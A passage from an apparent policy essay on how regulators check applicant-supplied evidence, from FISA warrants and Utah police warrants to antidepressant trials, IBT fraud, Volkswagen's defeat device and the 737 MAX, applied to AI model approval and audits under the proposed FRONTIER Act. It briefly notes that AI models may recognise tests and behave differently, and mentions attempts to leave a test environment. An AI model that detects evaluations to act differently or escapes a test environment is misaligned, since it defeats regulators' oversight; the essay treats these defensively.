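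The FBI's true statement about a witness was just as misleading. Its claim that Page had coordinated with Russia over the election rested entirely on reports by Christopher Steele, a private investigator whose research Trump's political opponents had funded. Steele's main source contradicted key parts of the reports when the FBI interviewed him. In the last two applications, the FBI told the court only that it had met the source and found him "truthful and cooperative". A judge would naturally have concluded that he had confirmed the reports. The Justice Department drew the same mistaken conclusion in 2018, when it cited the interview to the court as corroboration.

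DOJ OIG also found that an FBI lawyer had altered an email from the other agency about its relationship with Page. An FBI agent wanted a definite answer about that relationship before swearing to the final application, and the lawyer inserted the words "not a source" before forwarding him the email. The lawyer later pleaded guilty to altering it.

The other failures are harder to prevent with the threat of prosecution. DOJ OIG found no documentary or testimonial evidence that the case agents had deliberately misled anyone, though it did not find their explanations satisfactory. Some could not remember why they had left facts out, and others had not thought the facts important. A duty of candour requires applicants to recognise the weaknesses in their own case, which is hard for investigators who believe they have found a spy.

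Adding reviewers, the usual remedy, did not help. More senior officials than usual read the first Page application, but they all read the same incomplete account. Even a perfect Woods File would have left a large gap, because it has to show only that an application accurately reports what an informant said, not that the informant was right.

DOJ OIG declined to speculate about whether the judges would have refused the applications if they had known everything. But in January 2020, the court disclosed that the Justice Department now considered the evidence insufficient for at least the last two applications.

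### Twenty-nine more applications

The Page case was unusual, and investigators looked at it closely because it was politically explosive. To find out whether the problems were widespread, DOJ OIG examined a sample of 29 other applications concerning Americans. Horowitz (2020), the inspector general, reported the first results in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*. His auditors visited eight FBI offices and chose the sample from more than 700 applications. The FBI could not find the original Woods Files for four of the 29, and in three of those cases did not know whether one had ever existed. The auditors found apparent errors or poorly supported facts in all of the other 25, with an average of about 20 problems per application and about 65 in the worst one.

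The FBI and the Justice Department then checked the applications themselves. They reported 209 errors to the court, in 27 of the 29 applications, but judged only four of them material, meaning capable of influencing the decision on probable cause. In one of the four, the FBI had told the court that a target expressed support for an organisation but had left out that he did so to provoke the police. The department concluded that none of the errors had undermined probable cause. The auditors had found another 209 statements without adequate support in the Woods File, but the FBI located documents for these elsewhere.

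The department's defence is partly persuasive. The FBI counted about 2,651 factual statements in the first 14 applications it checked and flagged 64 of them, or about 2.4 per cent. Many of the errors were trivial, such as a quotation that read "will be ready" instead of "I'll be ready". The sample also can't be used to estimate a national error rate, because the auditors chose it by judgement rather than at random.

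However, the department was assessing its own mistakes, and DOJ OIG took no position on which were material. FBI statements emphasised spelling mistakes and wrong dates, but 124 of the 201 non-material errors reported by then were of other kinds. One application said a target had returned from one country when he had come from a different continent. Probable cause is also a fairly low standard, so an application can contain many errors and still meet it. If an authority required 99 per cent confidence that an AI model was safe, much smaller errors could change its decision.

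The audit's most serious limitation is that the auditors didn't look for missing facts. They compared each statement in an application with the supporting documents, so they could find a false statement but not a relevant fact that the agent had omitted. Omissions were the main problem in the first Page application. The small number of material errors is therefore weak evidence that the FBI was telling the court everything it should. The National Security Division began checking a sample of applications for completeness in May 2020.

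The FBI later searched for missing Woods Files across more than 7,000 applications from January 2015 to March 2020. DOJ OIG found that the files for at least 183 had been missing or incomplete. Staff had to rebuild many of them, sometimes from scratch. In November 2020, the Justice Department told the court that the FBI had "accounted for" all its files but did not mention how many it had needed to repair, so the judges could not tell from this how badly the procedure had failed.

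Government lawyers had earlier reviewed 42 applications from the same eight offices and found about 390 problems in 39 of them, but nobody at FBI headquarters had analysed the pattern. The offices had known in advance which applications the lawyers would review, so they had time to find missing documents. The Justice Department has since stopped giving notice of its own reviews. Applications used to be sworn to by a manager at headquarters, who had to rely on the word of the agent who knew the case. Since July 2021, that agent has usually sworn to the application instead.

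### An outside advocate

Walton told the Senate in July 2013 that the law gave the court no mechanism for inviting outside views. Companies could challenge orders they received, and Yahoo had done so indirectly by refusing to comply with a government directive in 2007. But a company's interests may differ from those of the person under surveillance.

Congress responded in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 by creating a panel of outside experts. The court can appoint one as an *amicus curiae* ("friend of the court"), who advises the judges but is not a party to the case. It must do so if it thinks an application raises a novel or significant legal question, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. It may also appoint an amicus in other cases, for instance to explain a technology. Depending on the case, the amicus may argue for privacy and civil liberties but does not represent the target,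 who still does not know about the application.

An advocate for the other side should help a judge, for much the same reason that informants with opposing interests help a decision-maker in economic theory. But the 2015 law does not require an amicus for a routine application where the difficult questions are factual. An amicus in the Page case would have read the FBI's application, but would have needed access to the FBI's files to learn what the application omitted.

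In 2020, the Senate voted to have the court appoint an amicus more often, including in cases involving political campaigns, but the bill never became law. The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, passed in 2024, generally required an amicus when the court reviews the government's programme for collecting foreigners' communications. But it also confined the amicus to issues that the court has identified, which makes it harder for an outsider to raise a problem that the judges have not noticed.

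The court has also used an amicus to check on the applicant. In January 2020, it asked David Kris, a former head of the National Security Division, to assess the FBI's plans for preventing another Page case. He found the plans helpful but insufficient. Unlike an advocate in a single application, he could examine how the FBI prepared all its applications.

### Challenging a warrant afterwards

People charged after an ordinary police search have a better chance of exposing a bad warrant application, because they can usually read it. The US Supreme Court set out the test for challenging one in *Franks v. Delaware* (1978). Police investigating a rape had stated in their application that two of Jerome Franks's colleagues had described his usual clothes to them. Franks said the colleagues would deny speaking to the officers who made that statement, and he wanted a hearing to prove it. Delaware's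 courts refused, but the Supreme Court ruled that a defendant could challenge a sworn application in this way.

To get a hearing, a defendant must make a substantial preliminary showing, normally with evidence from witnesses, that the officer included a false statement deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth. Negligence or an innocent mistake isn't enough. The statement must also have been necessary to the finding of probable cause. At the hearing, the defendant must prove the deliberate or reckless falsehood on the balance of probabilities. The judge then removes the false statement and decides whether the rest would still justify a search. If it would not, the prosecution cannot use the evidence the search produced.

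Lower courts have extended the test to omissions. They add the missing facts to the application and ask whether probable cause would remain. This is a practical way to judge materiality, but it works only when someone has discovered the missing facts. The test also doesn't cover serious errors that are careless but not reckless.

Targets of the secret court's orders can rarely use the test. Most never learn that they were under surveillance. Prosecutors must notify a defendant if they intend to use the evidence, but can ask the judge to review the application privately. In 2014, a federal judge in Chicago ordered the government to show the application to the lawyers of Adel Daoud, a terrorism suspect, but an appeals court overturned the order. One of the appeal judges, Ilana Rovner, agreed with the result but acknowledged that a defendant can hardly show that an application contains a falsehood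 without seeing it. Page was never charged, and the errors in his case came to light because DOJ OIG could search the FBI's records.

A later challenge also cannot undo a search. In March 2020, police with a warrant broke into Breonna Taylor's home in Louisville and shot her dead. The judge had reportedly signed five warrants for such forced entries in 12 minutes.

### Three minutes and a 98 per cent approval rate

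*Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) examines more than 33,000 warrant applications that police in Utah filed over three years through an electronic system, which recorded when judges opened and decided each one. Judges approved over 93 per cent on first submission and 98 per cent eventually. The median review took three minutes, and one application in ten went from opening to approval in a minute or less.

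An adult reads roughly 240 words a minute, so three minutes is enough for about 700 words. Given the length and complexity of the applications, de Figueiredo and colleagues concluded that judges had probably not read many of the approved ones carefully or in full. They also read a random sample of approved warrants and found some where review had clearly failed. The Utah Judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that the article contained inaccuracies and had problems with its methods. But in 1985, researchers who watched 84 warrant proceedings recorded a similar median time of two minutes and 12 seconds.

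The approval rate is much weaker evidence of careless review than the reading times. Police officers know roughly what judges will accept and can drop or improve weak applications before submitting them. Suppose officers consider 100 searches, and a strict judge would refuse 30 of them. If the officers drop 28 of those 30, the judge receives 72 applications and approves 70, or 97 per cent. A judge who approved nearly every application without reading it could have the same rate.

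Walton made this argument about his own court, which critics called a rubber stamp because it approved over 99 per cent of applications. That figure covered only final applications, so it left out those the government had withdrawn after learning that a judge was likely to refuse. When the court began counting changes, it found that its questions or actions had led to substantive ones in 24.4 per cent of matters between July and September 2013. Walton acknowledged that whether a change was substantive could be a matter of judgement.

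Judges hearing ordinary wiretap applications looked even less strict by the same measure. They refused only five of 13,593 from 2008 to 2012, though those applications may also have been revised before the final version. Counts of changes and withdrawals are more informative than approval rates, but neither can show how many bad applications a court approved. A judge who questions every sentence can make the government improve its account and still not learn what it has omitted. To measure how often that happens, someone has to compare the applications with the files behind them.

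### How far the comparison with AI goes

DOJ OIG and Walton described surveillance, and de Figueiredo and colleagues described police searches. Their findings apply to AI developers only by analogy, and that analogy needs testing. A developer seeking approval is in a similar position to an applicant in these courts, since both select the evidence and want the request granted. But the applicant in these courts is the state and the affected party is usually one person, whereas a developer is a private company whose model may affect millions of people.

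| | Police search warrant | Secret surveillance order | Approval of an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can contest it later | A defendant, if the case reaches court | In practice, almost nobody | The developer would have reason to contest a refusal; the law would have to say who else can contest an approval |
| Whether the affected party sees the file | Usually, after charges | Almost never | Probably not, because it contains trade secrets and security details |
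| Whether the decision-maker can investigate | The judge can question the officer | The judges can question the agency and demand more information from it | Officials could test the model if the law gave them access |
| How often the applicant returns | Very often | The FBI made over 7,000 applications in about five years | A few developers, perhaps several times a year each |

An AI authority could have a major advantage over these judges. Under the American AI Security Act, for instance, NSA staff could examine the model as well as the file, although examining a finished model would not reveal earlier failures the developer had not disclosed.

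Approval of a model that only the developer's staff use is the closest parallel to a secret surveillance order, because the people the model might harm do not know there is anything to contest.

Repeated applications give the authority some leverage. After the Page report, Collyer questioned whether the information in the FBI's other applications was reliable, which put far more at stake for the FBI than one surveillance order. An AI authority could likewise reopen a developer's earlier approvals after finding a serious omission. But repetition can also carry mistakes from one application to the next. Some FBI agents renewing an order checked only the new statements, although the rules required them to recheck the old ones. A developer could easily do the same when it adapts the safety case for its last model to a more capable one.

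Authorities could test the analogy with an audit like the one DOJ OIG carried out. Auditors would trace a random sample of claims in developers' submissions to the original logs. They would also need to search those logs for unfavourable results missing from the submissions.

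## Approval of medicines, pesticides, cars and aircraft on the applicant's evidence

A company that wants to sell a medicine, pesticide, car or airliner must show that the product is acceptably safe. An AI developer's task is closer to this than to a police officer's application for a warrant. In all four industries, the applicant plans and pays for the tests. Each industry has had a well-documented case in which those tests misled somebody, and the cases differ in what was missing and how people discovered the problem.

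### What the FDA saw and doctors did not

In the United States, a new medicine needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company tests it in clinical trials, in which some patients typically get the medicine and others a placebo, an inactive pill that looks the same.

The FDA becomes involved before a trial has any results. A company must register every trial it intends to use in its application, and each trial's protocol, or written plan, must set out exactly how the company will collect and analyse the data. The protocol names a primary outcome, the measurement that decides whether the trial has succeeded, such as the change in patients' scores on a depression scale. The company must later report the results using the planned methods and hand over the raw data, which FDA statisticians reanalyse.

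Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's files with what doctors could read. They searched for a journal article about each of 74 trials, which involved 12,564 patients and tested 12 antidepressants that the FDA had approved between 1987 and 2004.

| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive, unlike the FDA | No article found |
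|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every article would have counted 48 positive trials out of 51 (94 per cent), whereas the FDA counted 38 out of 74 (51 per cent). The journals presented 11 trials more favourably than the FDA had. In all 11, the medicine had failed on the primary outcome, but the articles highlighted another result, and nine of them left out the primary outcome.

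The articles also made the medicines look stronger. Researchers measure a medicine's strength by its effect size, which is the difference between the average results on the medicine and on the placebo, divided by a measure of how much patients vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The effect size was 0.41 in the journals but 0.31 in the FDA's data, an exaggeration of about a third, and the exaggeration for individual medicines ranged from 11 to 69 per cent. All 12 medicines still beat the placebo when Turner and colleagues combined the trials of each one, so the study does not show that the FDA was wrong to approve any of them. The study also could not determine whether companies had kept the bad results back or journals had rejected them.

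The FDA had more complete evidence because it knew which trials existed before anyone knew their results, and a company could not quietly replace a disappointing primary outcome with a better one. Collecting evidence this way largely solves the problem of a developer submitting five clean runs without disclosing how many it did in total.

The FDA has traditionally wanted at least two successful trials, but how much these prove depends on how many trials the company ran in total. At the usual standard of statistical significance, a useless medicine has about a 2.5 per cent chance of beating the placebo by luck in any one trial, so its chance of succeeding in two trials out of two is 1 in 1,600. If the company runs ten trials, the chance of at least two successes is about 1 in 40.

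The public did not automatically learn what the FDA knew. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, which drew on the agency's files for six antidepressants, reports that the released documents left out the average improvement in nine trials that had failed to show a significant benefit. A law Congress passed in 2007 requires companies to register most trials in a public database and post results there. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) followed up Turner's 2008 study and found that reporting had improved for newer antidepressants, but that journals had accurately reported only 7 of the 15 negative trials, compared with all 15 positive ones.

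Raw data can also be invented, which is why FDA inspectors visit some of the clinics where trials take place. In 2002 they inspected the Alabama practice of Anne Kirkman Campbell, who had recruited about 400 patients for a study of the antibiotic Ketek. She had fabricated data and later went to prison. David Ross, a doctor who had worked on the FDA's review of Ketek, complained in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2007 that the agency's outside advisers had voted on the drug without hearing about the fraud. The same year, the health department's inspector general estimated that the FDA had inspected only about 1 per cent of trial sites over several years.

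### A laboratory that invented its data

Pesticide makers apply to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for approval, and much of their evidence comes from feeding the chemical to animals. By the early 1970s, many of them were paying Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), a company near Chicago, to run these tests. According to *“Ashamed” to Put His Name to It* (Rosner and Markowitz, 2023), IBT carried out about 22,000 toxicology studies, 35 to 40 per cent of all those done in private American laboratories.

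Wild rats got into IBT's animal rooms and chewed the feet of the caged rats. Dead animals decomposed until nobody could examine their tissues, and staff replaced them with live ones without recording it. Philip Smith, an assistant toxicologist, testified that his supervisor, Paul Wright, had made up body weights "out of his head" to fill gaps in the records. The reports the government received still looked complete and scientific.

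IBT's customers were sometimes at fault too. Wright came to IBT from Monsanto, its largest customer, and later went back. In 1975 a Monsanto manager objected to a draft that described one of the company's industrial chemicals as "slightly tumorigenic", and IBT changed the wording to "does not appear to be carcinogenic". Rosner and Markowitz have both been expert witnesses against Monsanto, and the company maintained before the trial that Wright was innocent. But their account relies on internal company documents and sworn testimony.

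The fraud came to light in 1976, when Adrian Gross, an FDA investigator, read an IBT report on the painkiller naproxen and thought the results looked unrealistic. He visited the laboratory and obtained the raw data, where he kept finding the abbreviation "TBD/TDA", which meant that an animal's body was too badly decomposed to examine. An official who read only the final report could have suspected a problem with the study but could not have proved it. Even the raw data were at risk, because IBT shredded documents in June 1977, which its president called "entirely inadvertent".

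FDA auditors rejected 618 of the 867 IBT studies they checked, or more than 70 per cent, according to Wilder's (2025) history of laboratory rules. The EPA reported in 1983 that 16 per cent of the IBT studies it had reviewed were valid, and The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sets a deadline for pesticide makers* (1983) put the number of invalid tests at 801. None of these figures is a rate of fraud. The EPA counted a study as invalid if the manufacturer chose not to audit it, so its total may include studies that nobody had checked.

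The EPA first compared IBT's reports with the raw data and then searched each chemical's file for other studies that might fill the gap. This took so long that in April 1982 the agency announced it would assume a study had to be replaced unless the manufacturer could convince it otherwise. Most of the pesticides nevertheless stayed on sale. In July 1983, seven years after Gross's visit, the EPA threatened to withdraw 34 of them unless their makers supplied new data within 90 days, but it made an exception for makers that promised to supply the data later. The EPA would have refused a new product for lack of evidence, but it evidently found it much harder to remove one that farmers were already using.

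A federal court convicted Wright and two other former IBT officials in October 1983. Eleven days later the EPA announced its Good Laboratory Practice standards, which it described as a response to the allegations against IBT (EPA, 1983). The FDA had issued similar rules in 1978. They cover study plans, equipment, the handling of animals, internal quality checks and record-keeping. The laboratory still works for the company seeking approval, but it must keep records that let an inspector trace a published number back to the animal it came from.

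Inspectors do this by auditing a finished study against its raw data and then visiting the laboratory to watch work in progress. The EPA also lists the submission of all raw data among its safeguards. But GAO's *Pesticide Safety* (2014), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the EPA had inspected only 51 to 80 of about 1,400 laboratories each year. At that rate, a laboratory would be inspected about once every 20 years on average. The number of inspectors had fallen from eight to four. Most inspections took place after the EPA had approved the pesticide. In the previous five years, officials had not refused or revoked any registration because of an inspection, though they had ordered companies to repeat studies.

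The EPA gave laboratories ten days' notice of inspections. *EPA Good Laboratory Practice Program Regulatory Update*, a presentation by an EPA official (Armstead, 2026), still includes a rehearsal among the preparations for an inspection. A rehearsal can genuinely improve record-keeping, but it can also hide bad habits, much as advance warning gave FBI offices time to find missing documents. The standards did not end fraud. In 1991 the EPA announced that it was investigating Craven Laboratories in Texas for falsifying pesticide data, and the company's owner later went to prison.

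Some of the strongest demands for more inspections came from the industry. Manufacturers told GAO that they could lose business abroad if a laboratory could not prove its compliance, because many countries accept foreign safety data only from government-inspected laboratories. AI developers that want to sell in several countries might have a similar reason to welcome inspectors.

### Cars that recognised the test

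In the United States, a manufacturer measures a new car model's exhaust in a laboratory, with the car on rollers and a driver following a fixed pattern of speeds. The EPA repeats the test on some models. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen's diesel cars passed this test using a defeat device, software that used the steering wheel's position, speed, air pressure and engine running time to work out whether the car was on the rollers. The emissions controls worked fully only when the software detected the test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

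Volkswagen's application was also false because it left out this software, even though manufacturers had to list any software that altered the emissions controls. Even an honest tester could not have exposed the omission by repeating the official test, because the cars would have passed again.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2013 without looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had paid them to measure emissions from diesel cars sold in the United States in ordinary driving. They tested three cars on the road with portable equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW generally stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens passed when California's regulator tested them on rollers.

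This still did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated, and for more than a year the company blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 it recalled about 500,000 cars for what it described as a repair. US prosecutors later established that Volkswagen had also used repairs to install software that recognised the test more precisely. California tested the cars again, found little improvement and kept asking questions. Regulators then made clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels without an explanation, and the need for that approval led the company to admit the cheating in September 2015.

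The EPA then told manufacturers that it would also test cars in ways they could not predict. The European Union had already been developing an on-road test, which became compulsory for new models in September 2017. At first, cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, to allow for measurement error and to give manufacturers time to adapt.

The same problem may arise with AI even if no engineer is dishonest, because the models that now distinguish tests from real use may have learned to do so in training without their developers intending or noticing it. At Volkswagen, someone had to decide to write the software that detected emissions tests.

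### What Boeing did not tell the regulator

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor activated flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in 2017 with a great deal of help from Boeing. Under a system called delegation, the agency authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to check on its behalf that a design meets the rules. About 1,500 people at Boeing did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. The FAA delegates this work because the manufacturer's engineers know the design best and the agency cannot hire enough people to check every part, but it then relies on people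 whose careers depend on the applicant.

Boeing first described MCAS to the FAA as a minor addition that would operate only in rare conditions at high speed. In 2016, engineers extended it to lower speeds and let it move the aircraft's horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Boeing did not send the FAA a revised safety assessment reflecting these changes. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff had known about the change, but key certification engineers and the people who decided on pilot training had not. They lacked this information partly because of Boeing and partly because FAA offices did not share it with each other.

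In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged that the outcome would have been catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would react within about four seconds. The House Transportation Committee, which investigated the crashes, found in 2020 that at least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA had known about the result and had not told the agency.

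Boeing had a strong commercial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. A requirement for simulator training would have made the aircraft less attractive to airlines, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each one if the FAA imposed it. The FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. A jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, in 2022, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not kept him informed. An employee who deals with the regulator may not know everything that others in the company know.

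Most of this came out only after the Indonesian crash. The recovered flight recorder showed that the software had forced the nose down more than 20 times. Many pilots learned only then that MCAS existed. An FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and the second crash came three months after the analysis.

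Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires airliner manufacturers to tell the FAA about the functions and possible failures of any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. They must also disclose any failure they expect to be hazardous or catastrophic, and any new information that would materially alter what they have submitted. These duties apply even where the FAA has delegated the checking, and breaking them can lead to civil penalties. The Act also forbids managers to interfere with employees who act for the FAA.

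MCAS clearly falls within the first of these duties. A future hazard may not, and its disclosure will then depend on whether the manufacturer has identified it in its own analysis. An AI law could copy both parts of this approach by listing behaviours that developers must always report, such as attempts to leave a test environment, and adding a general duty to report dangers not on the list.

### What could work for AI

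No official in these cases discovered the problem just by reading the application more carefully. Gross came closest, but he needed IBT's raw data to confirm his suspicion. Each way the problems were discovered has a possible counterpart in AI.

| What exposed the problem | Counterpart for an AI model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Trials registered in advance, with raw data (antidepressants) | A register of planned safety tests, with every transcript | Developers also run thousands of informal tests |
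| Raw data and a visit (IBT) | Original logs, and an inspection of the systems that produced them | Logs may be incomplete, or too large to search without the developer's tools |
| A measurement the applicant did not control (Volkswagen) | The regulator's own tests, in conditions the developer cannot predict | The model may still recognise a test |
| Harm (737 MAX) | Incidents that victims notice and report | Harm may be irreversible, or nobody may trace it to the model |

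The FDA's method depends on an agreed endpoint, a measure of success that everybody accepts in advance. Car regulators use grams of pollutant per mile. There is no such measure of whether an AI model is safe, and METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol differed greatly depending on the scoring rule. But antidepressant trials also use an imperfect endpoint, a questionnaire that only approximates how depressed someone is. Turner and colleagues avoid claiming that the methods agreed with the FDA were the best available. Fixing those methods in advance was valuable because it stopped companies from choosing among the results afterwards, and an AI authority could likewise fix an imperfect test in advance.

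The speed of change is a more serious obstacle. A pill approved in 1990 contains the same chemical today, so its trials are still relevant, but AI developers keep changing their models. The FDA already faces a milder form of this problem with medical devices that use AI. Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers seek approval for a plan that describes future changes and how they will be tested. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This suits a device that gradually gets better at reading the same kind of scan, but it would suit a frontier model much less well because the model's new abilities are hard to forecast.

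AI regulators also have less expertise. The FDA can rely on generations of medical statisticians and the FAA on decades of accident investigations, whereas the EU's AI Office has a small staff and works in a field where researchers still disagree about the tests. The 737 MAX shows that an agency's expertise may not help if the people who have the relevant fact do not realize that a colleague needs it.

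In other respects, AI is easier to check than any of the four products. Repeating a two-year rat study takes two years, and the IBT rats could not be re-examined. An authority with a copy of a model and enough computing power can repeat a short test a thousand times in a day. It can also change one condition at a time, such as whether the prompt looks like a test, and see whether the behaviour changes. The West Virginia researchers did this with cars, at much greater cost per measurement. Long tests of agents remain expensive, and a copy of the model alone may behave differently from the product, which also includes filters, instructions and software tools.

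Software can also record its own use automatically, whereas IBT's staff had to write down each rat's weight by hand. A developer could compute a hash of each log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and send it to the regulator the same day. The developer could keep the log itself, and if the regulator later demanded it, officials could recompute the hash to see whether the file had changed. They could also compare hashes of the model's parameters to confirm that the version they tested was the version on sale. A hash cannot show that the log was complete or accurate when the developer made it. If IBT had hashed Wright's invented weights, the hash would have confirmed only that nobody had altered them since.

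Who pays for the checking can also affect the results. IBT depended on the companies whose chemicals it tested, and a later experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat, India, measured how much this kind of arrangement can distort findings.

### Known because they failed

These cases became famous because something went wrong and somebody found out, so they cannot show how often approval on the applicant's evidence works. Thousands of other medicines, pesticides, cars and aircraft have gone through the same systems without a scandal. Some were probably safe, and others may have had faults that nobody noticed.

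The antidepressant study is a partial exception because it covered every eligible trial of all 12 medicines instead of starting from a known fraud. It therefore shows how often the journals and the FDA disagreed. But it used the FDA's file as the standard of comparison, so it could not measure how often that file was wrong or incomplete.

Testing products that nobody has accused gives a better idea of how widespread a problem is. After the Volkswagen scandal, Britain's Department for Transport tested 37 popular diesel models in 2016. It found no defeat device like Volkswagen's in other companies' cars, but cars built to the latest standard emitted on average about six times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. Most of the gap between test and road emissions therefore came from the way other manufacturers had designed cars that passed the official test legally, rather than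 from one company's dishonesty.

Random inspection could produce a similar estimate for applications. If 5 per cent of laboratories were falsifying data and an inspection always revealed it, a random sample of 60 would include none of them with probability 0.95^60, or about 4.6 per cent. Sixty clean inspections would therefore be good evidence that the true share was below 5 per cent. The EPA inspected about 60 laboratories each year, but it chose most of them by criteria such as the time since the last visit and the severity of earlier findings. This is a sensible way to catch offenders, but it makes the results hard to generalise. There are too few frontier developers to sample in this way, though an authority could sample the claims in their submissions.

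## Independent audit

An independent audit gives a regulator a second source of information about a developer. Someone outside the company examines its logs and systems, interviews its staff, and reports whether the company's account is accurate. But an outside firm can depend on the company almost as much as an employee does, as Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) depended on the makers of the chemicals it tested. An audit's value therefore depends on who controls each step, from choosing the auditor to responding to the findings.

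A compliance audit checks whether a developer follows its own published rules. An adequacy assessment judges whether those rules would keep risk acceptably low if the developer followed them. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require both. Compliance audits would apply to "large" developers, which have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and, over three years, have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Adequacy assessments would apply only to "very large" developers, which have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period.

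### From appointment to follow-up

Under the bill, a large developer would hire and pay a compliance auditor every year. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the auditor's conclusions. But the developer could hire a different firm the following year, so an auditor that wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient, even if the developer never asks. Competing firms also have a reason to seem undemanding.

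The bill ties the scope of the audit to the developer's "frontier AI framework", a public document that explains how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The developer writes the framework, subject to minimum requirements that the Commerce Department would set, so it largely decides what the auditor can hold it to. A developer that promises only "rigorous testing", rather than a number the auditor can check, such as 500 attempts to break a safeguard, could meet that commitment with almost any amount of testing.

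The auditor would get access to all the records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" for the work. The two sides may disagree about what is necessary, and the developer has the documents. The developer could also make auditors read them on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions make theft harder, but an auditor who reads thousands of pages of logs without taking notes will struggle to notice contradictions between them.

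Auditors who test a model themselves usually need the developer's computing power and tools, and sometimes a version of the model without its filters. A developer could give them too little time, or a version that differs from the one its staff use. Auditors who check existing test runs should choose the sample themselves, because a regulator may learn nothing from five clean runs that the developer picked.

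Developers normally see a draft of the report. This is reasonable, because auditors make mistakes and may unknowingly reveal a secret. Seeing the draft also lets the developer negotiate the wording, as Monsanto did with IBT. An auditor could discourage this by keeping every draft and giving the regulator a list of the changes the developer requested.

The finished compliance report would go to the developer, which would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer could redact trade secrets and security details if it explained why. The bill is unclear about what officials would see. One clause gives the Attorney General and the under secretary of commerce in charge of the system a redacted report on request. Another requires the developer to send the under secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. Together, the clauses seem to give the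 under secretary the full report. The officials who could sue the developer, the Attorney General and the state attorneys general who have opted in, would apparently get only the redacted one.

If the auditor finds a breach, the developer can either start complying with its framework or amend it to allow the practice. Breaking the framework is a violation under the bill, with civil penalties of up to $1 million a day, so the audit report could be strong evidence against the company. An amendment would not excuse the earlier breach, but the next audit would use the weaker rule, and the developer would have up to 30 days after a material change to publish its reasons.

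### Following the rules and having good ones

Suppose a developer's framework promises that five biologists will spend a week trying to get each new model to help with a pathogen. A compliance auditor would check that five qualified people did the work, that it lasted a week and that the company recorded what they found. An adequacy assessor would ask whether five people could find the danger in a week. Two competent auditors would probably reach the same answer, but two competent assessors might well disagree.

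Compliance is also harder to check when the rules change often. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. An annual auditor would have to establish which version applied to each decision. Frequent revision may be sensible in a fast-moving field, but a developer could weaken its rules with each revision and still pass a compliance audit by following the version in force at the time.

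Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would have to hire an "independent verification organisation" with a government licence. To get the licence, an organisation would submit its methods and evidence of its independence to the Commerce Department. The licensed organisation would examine the developer's framework, management and monitoring, including for models that only employees use, and report at least every six months.

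These reports would go to the developer and the department at the same time, so the developer could not delay bad news or soften it after seeing the final version. They would have to describe any limits on the assessor's access. The lead assessor would also certify that the report omits no material information, so checking only whether statements are accurate would not be enough. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will correct any problems, and the assessor would have another seven to judge whether the plan is good enough. An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model.

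The bill's standard for a good result is surprisingly permissive. A model's catastrophic risk is acceptable if its anticipated benefits outweigh it, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the model would pass if its expected benefits were $2 billion. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the expected damage is $10 billion and the same model fails. Nobody can reliably tell these two probabilities apart for an event that has never happened. The benefits are uncertain too, and the developer will usually supply the forecast. An assessor that accepted an optimistic forecast would give the developer back much of the control that the licence was meant to remove.

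The department would have to revoke an organisation's licence if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless the organisation had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This gives assessors a strong reason to put problems in writing. But they would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without this immunity, few firms might risk assessing a model whose failure could cost billions. However, the immunity leaves the threat of losing their licence as their main reason to be careful.

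### Pollution audits in Gujarat

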